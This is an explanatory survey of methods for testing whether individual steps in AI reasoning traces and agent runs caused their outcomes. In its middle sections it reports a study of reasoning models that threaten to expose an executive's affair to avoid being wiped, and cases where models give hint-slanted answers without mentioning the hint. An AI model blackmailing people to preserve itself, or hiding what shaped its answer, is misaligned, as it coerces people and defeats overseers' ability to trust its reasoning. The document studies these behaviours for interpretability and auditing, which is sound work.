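Resampling can also show how one line affects later lines. In another trace, the model was working out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, which made its total 187 instead of 188 and its difference 89 instead of 90. Writing down the total of 187 made the model 22 percentage points less likely to recheck the hundreds place later. A later remark, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", made several rechecks 25 to 32 percentage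 points more likely, but the trace still ended in a wrong answer. A flawed step can do harm by making a later check less likely, and an assessor who compares only final answers won't see this.

### When the model writes the mistake again

Removing a line doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it. In the trace that dated the Hubble telescope's launch to 1992, the model may have learned the wrong year. If so, when it restarts without that line, it may write something harmless in its place and then put 1992 in the next sentence. The answer stays wrong, so the line looks unimportant even though the wrong year determines the result.

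Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing the content repeatedly:

1. Restart just before the sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the removed one.
3. If it is close enough to count as a repeat, restart again from just before it.
4. Stop when no repeat appears.

They call the number of rounds that the content survives its resilience. They then calculate importance again, this time keeping only continuations in which the content never returns:

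$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \geq i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Their main test was a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails. It learns that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at five o'clock and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

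Sentences about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, even though they look like an obvious motive. They disappeared after one to four rounds, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that otherwise blackmails half the time, 0.003 corresponds to a change of about four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan mattered much more. Under the simpler measure, which allows content to return, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

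The high score for planning is partly a product of how the new measure works. A model that blackmails Kyle has usually written down a plan to do so, so discarding every continuation that contains such a plan also discards most of the blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. The low score for survival talk is more trustworthy, because this kind of filtering is more likely to exaggerate an effect than to hide one.

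Macar and colleagues tested whether a model's statements about its own survival made a difference. They don't claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so a model could respond to the threat without ever writing about its survival.

For an ordinary flawed step, it helps to report two results, one from removing the line once and one from also preventing the model from restating its content. If only the second changes the answer, the answer depended on the model's mistaken belief rather than on that particular sentence, and correcting the sentence in the trace won't stop the model from making the same mistake in later runs.

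### Edits the model could have written itself

A replacement line is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Most corruption tests use off-policy edits, such as a handwritten error. Macar and colleagues compared the two in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took others from other models or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they restarted the model at the same point many times and chose sentences it wrote that had the intended meaning.

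The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models made threats or exposed Kyle. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail traces, the models continued as if nothing had changed after 11% of the on-policy sentences and 25% to 28% of the off-policy ones.

The handwritten insertions may have been weaker than the model's own partly because they were less relevant. A typical handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could refer to anything. One of the model's own was "However, that's speculative", written right after a far-fetched idea about getting hold of Kyle's passcode. A handwritten sentence that criticized the same idea might have worked nearly as well. The researchers also had an AI agent write insertions that the model was likely to produce, but these were still weaker than the model's own.

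In mathematics the pattern partly reversed. Models ignored 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of on-policy ones, perhaps because a mathematical correction depends less on context. Changing 190 to 180 by hand is therefore less of a concern than writing a change of mind into a trace about a moral choice.

When an assessor restarts the model just before a flawed step, the model often gets the step right in some of the continuations. Those correct versions of the step are on-policy corrections, and she can compare the answers that follow them with the answers that follow the flaw. If the model never gets the step right in 100 attempts, she has to write the correction herself and should say so in her report.

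### Hints that spread through the whole trace

Sometimes the error isn't in any single line. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which this hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace in which the model gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

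They then cut each trace after its first sentence, attached that sentence to the question with the hint removed, and ran 100 continuations. They repeated this with the cut after each later sentence. The rate of wrong answers usually rose gradually along the trace. It would have jumped at a single sentence if that sentence had carried the hint's influence. The model seemed to make many small choices that favoured the hinted answer, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. It wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

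The text alone could lead a model that hadn't seen the hint to the hinted answer, so the reasoning in these traces influenced the answer, even though it left out the hint that had slanted it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", as opposed to the model settling on an answer first and then inventing a justification. However, they chose questions on which the hint had worked, and hints of this kind fail to change a model's answer more than 80% of the time.

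An assessor who tests such a trace one line at a time could find that each line has a small effect and wrongly conclude that nothing in the trace mattered. Rerunning the model from the question without the hint shows the hint's whole effect. Transplanting the trace in stages shows how much of that effect passed through the written reasoning.

### Decisive errors in the work of agents

An agent is a model that acts as well as writes, for instance by searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. Its record mixes reasoning with actions and their results, and can run to more than a hundred steps. When an agent fails, someone has to work out where it went wrong.

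Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a definition for teams of agents that later work has often adopted. Let $\tau$ be a run, with $Z(\tau) = 1$ if it failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run after somebody corrects the mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

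If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

Under the definition, the actions after the corrected step also change "accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that makes nearly every first mistake decisive, since a run with no mistakes from then on is bound to succeed. The definition therefore covers whether success was still possible, rather than whether this agent would have achieved it. In practice, three experts read the records and looked for the most serious mistakes. They needed about 84 hours for 184 failures and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

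Zhang and colleagues then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, look for the same mistakes. The models were best at finding the responsible agent when they read the whole record at once, with 53.5% accuracy. They were best at finding the decisive step when they went through the record step by step, but were right only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter runs, reading everything at once found the right step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero for every method.

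Some later test sets have stronger evidence for their labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes one, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted an error in each of thousands of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that failed as a result. But planting an error can leave clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the agent systems, no reasoning followed the planted error, so always choosing the last step with reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time.

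Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found a similar shortcut for natural failures in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Always choosing the last step, without reading any of the run, agreed with the labels 67% to 96% of the time. They also replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to look for an action that put success out of reach, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing, although nothing it had done prevented it from continuing.

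### Measuring where an agent loses its chance

Restarting the agent itself gives a better answer than reading its record. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with agents that fix bugs in real software. They restored the files as they stood after a given step, let the agent continue many times, and ran the software's own tests on each result. The share of successes estimates

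$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t]$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has done and seen up to step $t$. The loss at a step is $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. In a failed run these losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start, so each step has a share of the blame, and a step that improved matters has a negative share.

In one run, 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 succeeded. At step 6, the agent ran a file search and settled on the wrong part of the program, and none of the 32 continuations from after that step succeeded. Among 47 failed runs by the main agent, the biggest loss in success rate typically came a little over a quarter of the way through, usually while the agent was still reading files and had not yet changed any. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the losses. In the other 30, the agent's chances fell over several steps, so there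 is no good answer to which error was decisive.

Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to find the first mistake by reading. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. That comparison is a bit unfair to the models, because in simulations the measurement itself picked out the exact step only 28% of the time. More tellingly, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at all at 66% of the steps the models named. The two newest models also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

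Restarting has its own trap, which is that a failed agent may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They restore a simulated shop's back office to its state before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent finish the task five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and compare the two:

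$$\text{effect} = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{original}}}{k}$$

Here $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{original}}$ are the numbers of successful runs with the new and the original action, and $k$ is the number of runs with each action, in this case five. When the researchers repeated the original action at a random step, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, the researchers would have credited those successes to any correction they tested.

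In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email to him was missing something or never went out properly. Thirteen models each proposed one change. These are four of the proposals:

| Change | Successes after it | Successes with the original action | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
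| Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26, not €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Five runs on each side give only a rough estimate, but the last proposal shows how a plausible correction can make things worse. Over 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, though its lead over the other twelve models could be due to chance. There were five failures that no model repaired.

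Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work without correcting the original error. An agent that skipped the refund policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40 can recover if somebody makes it read the policy or corrects the payment. Their test suits an operator who wants the task done. Someone assessing a particular flawed step should correct that step, with the same placebo, instead of searching for the change that works best.

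### Cost, and actions nobody can undo

Resampling a whole trace takes a lot of compute. One trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, and running 100 continuations from each requires up to 14,400 continuations, or very roughly 30 million tokens. Testing a single suspected step takes only about 200 continuations, 100 from each of two starting points, plus more if the model keeps repeating the flaw. Shen and colleagues reduced the work by testing every fifth step or so with eight continuations, then narrowing in on the largest drop. They still used an average of 331 continuations per failed run, and each continuation required an agent to work through many steps.

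Another way to save computation is to pool many traces. For the job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, continued once from each sentence, and then grouped similar sentences together. On one résumé, remarking that the candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. This is the average effect of such a remark, which is useful for judging the model but is weak evidence about the single refusal an applicant wants to challenge.

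Rerunning an agent also requires restoring whatever it acted on. Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer at step 12. Deleting the refund from its record at step 20 doesn't return the money, so the agent continues with a record that contradicts the bank account. The assessor has to restart the agent from before step 12 and restore the account as well.

A saved state can be incomplete even when all the copies restored from it behave identically. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same saved state matched each other in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position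 of the random-number generator, and including it removed the differences. None of the differences changed the final result, but the test used a fixed script in place of a model, which might have reacted differently to a failed tool. Before testing a correction, an assessor should restart the agent with nothing changed and check that it behaves as it did in the original run, not just that the restarted copies match each other.

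Shen and colleagues compared each replayed step with the original record and dropped any run that didn't match. This removed about a quarter of their runs, because some programs print values that change every time. For *DoVer* (2025), an earlier system that tests explanations of agent failures by intervening and rerunning, it took considerable engineering to add save points to existing agent software. Even when the original model is still available, identical requests to a company's servers can produce different text, so the assessor usually has to compare success rates instead of expecting an exact replay.

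Steps that involve live websites, sent emails or payments are even harder to rerun. An assessor can replay a website's original responses, but only until the restarted agent requests a page that the original agent never opened. She can also build a copy of the site, or stop each run just before the agent acts and record what it was going to do. Stopping there is safe and is often enough to show whether a flawed step led to a harmful action, such as a wrongful refund, but it can't show what would have happened next.

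People are the hardest part to restore. Researchers often have another model play the customer, and the choice of model can affect the results. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with a local open model in that role, a failure detector that reads the agent's text ranked a failed run above a successful one about 55% of the time, down from about 81% and barely better than chance. If a flawed step led an agent to send a real customer a rude message, the assessor can find out how often the agent would have sent it without the flaw, but can only guess how that customer would have answered a polite one.

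## Testing inside the model whether the step was used

When an assessor edits a line and the answer stays the same, she often can't tell whether the model overrode the edit or never used the line. If she has access to the model's internal values, she can change those instead of the words.

### How activation patching works

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Each of the model's layers (36 in Qwen3-4B, a small open model) updates the list in turn, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. So when the model uses a name from an earlier line, it works from the numbers its layers have computed for that name.

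Activation patching replaces the numbers at one place with numbers from another run. Suppose a question asks for the rival of Zorp's mentor and gives these made-up facts:

- The mentor of Zorp is Grunkum.
- The rival of Grunkum is Tavo.
- The rival of Melpin is Osk.

The model writes Grunkum as step 1 and Tavo as step 2, then answers Tavo. To test step 1, the assessor does the following:

1. Change the first fact so that Zorp's mentor is Melpin, run the model, and save the activations at the tokens where it writes "Melpin" as step 1.
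2. Return to the original question and run the model up to the end of step 1, putting the saved numbers in place of its own at the tokens for "Grunkum", in one layer.
3. Let the model finish.

The text still says Grunkum. If the model now answers Osk, it took the mentor's name from step 1. If it still answers Tavo, either it found the answer another way or the patch didn't work. Any other answer suggests that the patch disrupted the calculation. Predicting the answer in advance makes the test strict, because random damage would rarely produce Osk.

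### Most steps passed in a small model

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran this test on 250 such puzzles, with chains of two to six steps. The invented names kept the model from relying on memorized facts. They used only runs where the model gave the right answer in the right format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. They also edited the text of the same steps, cut everything after the edit, and let the model continue.

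| Change made to Qwen3-4B's run | How often the answer moved to the target |
|---|---|
| Edit the step's text | 88.2% |
| Patch the fact in the question | 83% |
| Patch the step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random place outside the steps | 11.3% |
| Patch in a name from an unrelated puzzle | 1–15% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |

Patching the fact in the question gives roughly the highest figure the method can reach, and patching the step came close to that. Patching random places gave a low figure, so the location of the patch matters.

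The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and disappeared by layer 20, probably because information about the name had already passed to later tokens. The 76.9% comes from layer 8. Patching the first layers gave a slightly higher figure, but patching there is close to swapping the word itself.

In Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% of steps passed. The rate fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model stops using the steps it writes as problems get harder.

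A simpler explanation for part of that fall may be that the last step of each chain already names the answer, so the model can pass the test by copying it. The researchers must have patched last steps too, because they couldn't otherwise have run 851 tests on the larger model's 224 runs. The last step is half of a two-step chain but only a sixth of a six-step one, so copying could raise scores more on short chains. The larger model's steady rate suggests that last steps weren't much easier for it, but the smaller model may have relied more on copying.

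### What the gap between the two tests proves

On matched steps, the text edit moved the answer to the target 11.4 percentage points more often than the patch did. The gap was 20.2 points on two-step chains and 6.6 on six-step chains. In all, 111 steps passed only the text edit and 14 passed only the patch. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this as evidence that text editing overstates how often the answer depends on a step. They suggest that a model may change its answer because it rereads a trace that the edit has made inconsistent.

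The two tests disagree on about one step in seven, but the gap doesn't show which test is wrong. A text edit changes the name in every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where it can still affect later tokens. Patching also failed 17% of the time on the fact itself, even though the puzzle can't be solved without that fact. The text-edit score is higher than the 83% patching reached on the fact, so patching's misses could explain much of the gap.

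Editing the text also tests more directly than patching whether a false line changed the outcome. If changing the name in the line changes the answer to match, the outcome depends on the line, whichever route the information takes inside the model. Patching is more useful when a text edit leaves the answer unchanged, or when the model detects the edit and responds to it.

Patching could in principle show how the model reached 200 for 12 × 15 + 20 after getting the product wrong, as 190. It either used 190 and lost a ten in the addition, or ignored 190. Patching in activations from a run with a product of 170 would separate these possibilities. The model would answer 180 if it lost a ten again, 190 if it added correctly, and 200 if it ignored the product. Patching in the correct product, 180, would be a poor test, because the model would answer 200 both if it ignored the product and if it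 used it and added correctly.

### When a patch does nothing

Arithmetic has been harder to patch than names. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to change the carried 1 in additions by Olmo-3-7B, an open model. He paired problems so that changing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. After trying almost every layer on a small set of problems, he chose the most promising settings and tested the main one on 64 new pairs, where it never produced the predicted answer.

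The written working could still change the same model's answers. Dalton gave it ten traces that led to wrong answers, on problems it could solve without any working, and it repeated the wrong answer on seven of them. An earlier version of the model did so on all ten.

A name has its own tokens, but information about a carry may be spread across several lines and layers, or take a form that this kind of swap can't isolate. Dalton doesn't claim to know which. So if a patch doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the step. A patch that moves the answer to the predicted value is strong evidence that it did.

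### Whether the model had already settled on its answer

A flawed step is unlikely to have produced an answer that the model had settled on before writing it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where this happens. They cut a trace after each sentence, closed the reasoning, and added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model had to answer at once. They then recorded $p_i$, the model's confidence in its most likely answer after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

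$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning, then 0.12, 0.15, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.94 after sentences 1 to 5. Sentence 3 is the boundary because confidence rises by 0.75 there, so a flaw in sentence 4 probably didn't produce the answer.

Since $p_i$ measures confidence in any answer, a large rise could also come from a guess that the model later drops. Scalena and colleagues count the model as having a guess once its confidence passes the midpoint between its first and last values (0.52 here), and then check whether that guess matches the final answer. An assessor should make the same check at the boundary.

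They tested three open reasoning models with 14 to 26 billion parameters. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled abruptly. Its boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the test set. Gemma 4's often came after only 13% to 23%. Confidence stayed above the midpoint after the boundary in every trace, even though the models often later questioned or rechecked their answers.

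The team also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to five. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, these rates fell to 27% and 72%.

That comparison exaggerates the difference between early and late changes. The researchers kept the sound early reasoning in place when they made late changes, but when they made early changes they also removed everything after the boundary, which left the model no later text to help it recover. A late flaw can also sometimes matter, since heavy damage after the boundary still changed 28% of answers.

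A late flaw can also stop a model from correcting a wrong answer. Suppose a model reaches a wrong answer, makes a slip while checking it, and concludes that the answer is right. Cutting the trace before the check gives the same wrong answer, so the slip looks harmless, but a correct check might have led the model to correct the answer. In the trace about the number of bits in 66666, a slip in the conversion to decimal could have left the model at its wrong answer, 20. If the final answer is wrong and the flaw is in a check, the assessor should rerun the model from just before the check, wherever the boundary falls.

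### Why other studies find later commitment

Dalton forced answers in a similar way, partway through additions of four- and six-digit numbers. By the halfway point, at most 18.8% of traces in any group had reached the right answer and kept it from then on, rising to at most 44.4% by 80% of the way through. The models could often answer correctly before any working, did worse in the middle, and recovered near the end.

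The difference comes partly from the definitions. Dalton counts a model as committed only when it gives the correct answer at every later check, so a single partial result given mid-calculation delays commitment, and a model that ends with a wrong answer never commits. Scalena and colleagues look for the biggest jump in confidence and compare answers with the model's own final answer, right or wrong. They also left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where it may have settled on an answer before writing anything.

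The kind of reasoning probably matters too. Olmo adds column by column and has no complete answer until the last column. A reasoning model often finds an answer and then writes many sentences checking it, and those sentences come after the boundary.

Question difficulty and model size also seem to affect where in the trace steps stop influencing the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict the model's final answer. In DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the probes often succeeded near the start of the trace on general-knowledge questions, but their accuracy rose only gradually on graduate-level science questions. In smaller models, the answer became readable later. Scalena and colleagues, however, found that model family mattered more than difficulty. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay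 in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) puts the point where steps stop influencing the answer about 85% of the way through the trace on school word problems, and between 70% and 100% on a logic test. An assessor should therefore locate the boundary in the trace she is examining rather than rely on a published figure.

She should also be careful about treating a successful probe as evidence of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, their probe identified that name 96.6% of the time. A matching probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. A probe can succeed because the model is about to write a name, whether or not it has chosen that name as its answer. In Qwen3-8B, however, with different questions and a different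 probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to read. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found little sign of a precise overall plan early in the reasoning.

Some signals that probes pick up do affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the part of the activations associated with the answer changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases, though the effect varied a lot between models and tasks. Forcing an answer is usually the safer test because the model itself has to produce one, although this may make it commit earlier than it otherwise would.

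### Unlearning a step

If a model's reasoning includes a wrong launch date for the Hubble telescope, deleting that line doesn't remove the wrong date from what the model has learned. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues developed a test that targets this learned knowledge in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). They briefly retrain the model to make it less likely to write a given step, then ask the question again and have it answer without any reasoning. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on what the step expresses.

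In Llama 3 8B, retraining made the steps 21% to 48% less probable, depending on the test set. Retraining can also damage other abilities, so the researchers checked for that. At least 95.7% of the answers to other questions stayed the same, and the model's score on a general test fell only from 63.9 to 63.8.

An unchanged answer proves little, because the retraining may have failed to remove the knowledge or the model may have reached the answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how often the written reasoning is faithful. The method also tests the model's stored knowledge rather than the effect of the written line. It could work for the wrong launch date, but not for a fraction that the model miscopied from the question.

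Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, adapted the method to take earlier reasoning into account. They unlearn a step but keep the text that came before it, then measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes:

$$c_n = \left|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n \mid h_n) - \ell_{\text{unlearned}}(a_n \mid h_n)\,\right|$$

Here $h_n$ is the question and everything written before step $n$, $a_n$ is the answer the original model gives at that point, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of that answer's tokens. In two models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, unlearning high-scoring steps changed answers much more often than unlearning low-scoring ones. Accuracy on unrelated questions was similar after either kind of unlearning, so the difference wasn't simply due to high-scoring steps causing more general damage when removed.

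This score was designed to train models to write shorter reasoning and is less suitable for judging a flaw. It is always positive, so it doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt. It also concerns the answer the model would have given before the step. If a flawed step made the model switch from 14 to 5, the score measures confidence in 14 and doesn't show how the model came to choose 5.

### Removing shared concepts

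Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether reasoning draws on the same internal concepts as a direct answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. They ran each question with and without reasoning and found the features that were active at the answer in both runs. They then removed those features from the run without reasoning and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

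$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer before removal}) - P(\text{answer after removal})$$

Removing the shared features substantially lowered the probability, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. But a large overlap between the runs barely predicted a large fall. Questions with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than average to have an above-median fall. Two runs can therefore share many features that have little influence on the answer.

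Removing the most strongly active features had slightly more effect than removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter partly because they are strongly active. The test also covers the reasoning as a whole, and only on questions where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. An assessor could use the test to study how a model tends to reason, but would learn little from it about one flawed step.

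### Who can run these tests

Patching, unlearning and feature removal all require the model's weights (its parameters). Companies don't release the weights of their strongest models, so outside assessors usually have to rely on text edits and reruns. They may be able to locate a commitment boundary without the weights if the company lets them supply the start of the model's reply and either shows token probabilities or allows enough runs to estimate them.

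Most of the evidence for patching, unlearning and feature removal comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The clearest patching results also come from puzzles in which each step is a single name and the researcher can work out what the answer should become. An assessor can't predict a single new answer for a loan decision. If a trace falsely reports missed payments, she can patch in activations from a trace about an applicant who paid on time, repeat this over many runs, and see whether approvals become more common. She also needs to patch unrelated lines to find out how much of the change comes from the disruption that patching itself causes.

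A company can run such tests on its own models. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted some effort from explaining networks completely to safety work that should pay off within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That judgment is about monitoring, not activation patching, but an assessor has similar reason to supplement reruns with internal tests rather than replace them.

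Lindsey also writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like that may more often reach the right answer despite a flawed line. It may also make a decisive mistake that never appears in the trace, so the assessor has no line to edit.

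## Several supports or several errors at once

Most of the tests described so far change one step and leave the rest of the trace alone. When two steps could each have led to the same answer, changing only one may leave the answer unchanged, even if that step mattered.

### Two reasons for one rejection

Suppose a model handles insurance claims, and a homeowner asks for money to repair water damage. The model's trace contains a flawed reason, F, that her policy had lapsed, when it hadn't. It also contains a sound reason, V, that the pipe had leaked slowly for months, which the policy doesn't cover. The model rejects the claim. An assessor prepares four versions of the trace and has the model finish each one 100 times, with these invented results:

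| Reasons left in the trace | Rejections out of 100 |
|---|---|
| F and V | 95 |
| F only | 93 |
| V only | 94 |
| Neither | 20 |

Removing F alone prevents one rejection and removing V alone prevents two, but removing both prevents 75. An assessor who tested each reason only separately would conclude that neither changed the outcome, and might conclude that the model had ignored its written reasoning. The separate tests already give her the first three rows, so testing the removal of both takes only 100 more runs.

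The four versions must differ only in these two reasons. If a later line repeats that the policy had lapsed, she has to remove that line along with F. The opposite case, where the model needed both reasons to reject the claim, is easier to detect because removing either one would change the answer.

### Two fires and the NESS test

Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This test fails when two fires merge and burn a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would have burned without either one of the fires, so the owner would recover nothing from the people who lit them. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court avoided that result by asking whether the railway's fire was a substantial element in the damage. Philosophers who define causes by what would have happened without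 them face the same problem. David Lewis, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, set such symmetrical cases aside in 1973 because he had no firm opinion about them.

Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, proposed a more exact test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The set must consist of conditions that actually existed, but it doesn't have to include all of them. In the house example, one fire, the dry timber and the wind are enough to burn the house down without the other fire. The timber and wind alone wouldn't be enough, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning makes the other fire a cause too.

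F also passes the NESS test, at least roughly. When V is left out, the trace leads to rejection 93 times out of 100 with F and 20 times out of 100 without it. Wright had in mind conditions that guarantee a result, and a 93 percent rate is not a guarantee, so an assessor has to decide beforehand what rate counts as sufficient.

She also needs evidence that F contributed to the rejection when V was present. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, the late fire didn't cause the destruction, even though it would have been enough to. The runs with F alone show only that F can produce a rejection. The model may have relied on V and used F only when V was removed. Finding the commitment boundary or patching activations may help show whether F contributed when both were present, but an assessor who can do neither may have to report only that F could have produced the rejection.

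### The same-decision defence

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a decision made for both good and bad reasons in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure, had told a radio station about a school memo on teachers' dress. He had also made obscene gestures at two students. The school board cited both incidents when it decided not to renew his contract. The Constitution protected the call to the radio station but not the gestures.

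The Court held that Doyle had to show that the call was a substantial or motivating factor in the board's decision. The board could then defend itself by proving that it would probably have made the same decision without the call. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, making a protected call could leave a teacher better off than if he had never made it.

Under this rule, the rejection of the insurance claim stands. Even if the homeowner shows that F was a motivating factor, the insurer can point to the 94 rejections with V alone. The two tests are compatible because NESS identifies causes, while *Mt. Healthy* is used to decide whether to undo the result. Congress made a similar distinction for job discrimination in 1991. An employee who proves that race or sex was a motivating factor has proved a violation, but an employer who would have made the same decision anyway doesn't have to pay damages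 or rehire her.

An assessor should likewise record that F can cause a rejection, even if the insurer may let this one stand. A homeowner whose pipe burst suddenly would have no V in her file, and the same false statement about a lapsed policy would probably lead the insurer to reject her claim.

The insurer's defence depends on V being sound. If the first homeowner's pipe had burst suddenly, both reasons would be false, and the fair comparison would be with the last row of the table, where the model rejects only 20 claims. Wisconsin's highest court made a similar distinction in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). It held a railway liable for a fire that had merged with another, probably also started by people, but indicated that the railway might have escaped liability if the other fire had started naturally.

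### Testing a step with and without its context

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with them altered. They alter a step by adding or subtracting up to three from its numbers. If the step being tested has no numbers, they delete it. They then make the model answer immediately after the step, and record its confidence in the answer it gave after the full trace. They define

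$$N = P(y^* \mid C, s) - P(y^* \mid C, s')$$

$$S = P(y^* \mid C', s) - P(y^* \mid C', s')$$

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right)$$

where $s$ is the step, $C$ is the text before it, $y^*$ is the model's original answer, and $s'$ and $C'$ are the altered versions. $N$ measures whether the model needs the step when it has its other reasoning, and $S$ measures whether the step can support the answer when that reasoning is damaged.

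If V comes before F in the insurance trace, the table gives F an $N$ of 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 and an $S$ of 0.93 − 0.20 = 0.73. Its score is 0.37, so F no longer looks idle.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B met this definition, as did about 35% of those written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in another large model's traces, accuracy mostly held up, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Deleting many steps together is better evidence than deleting each one separately, because it shows that the model could do without many of these steps at once.

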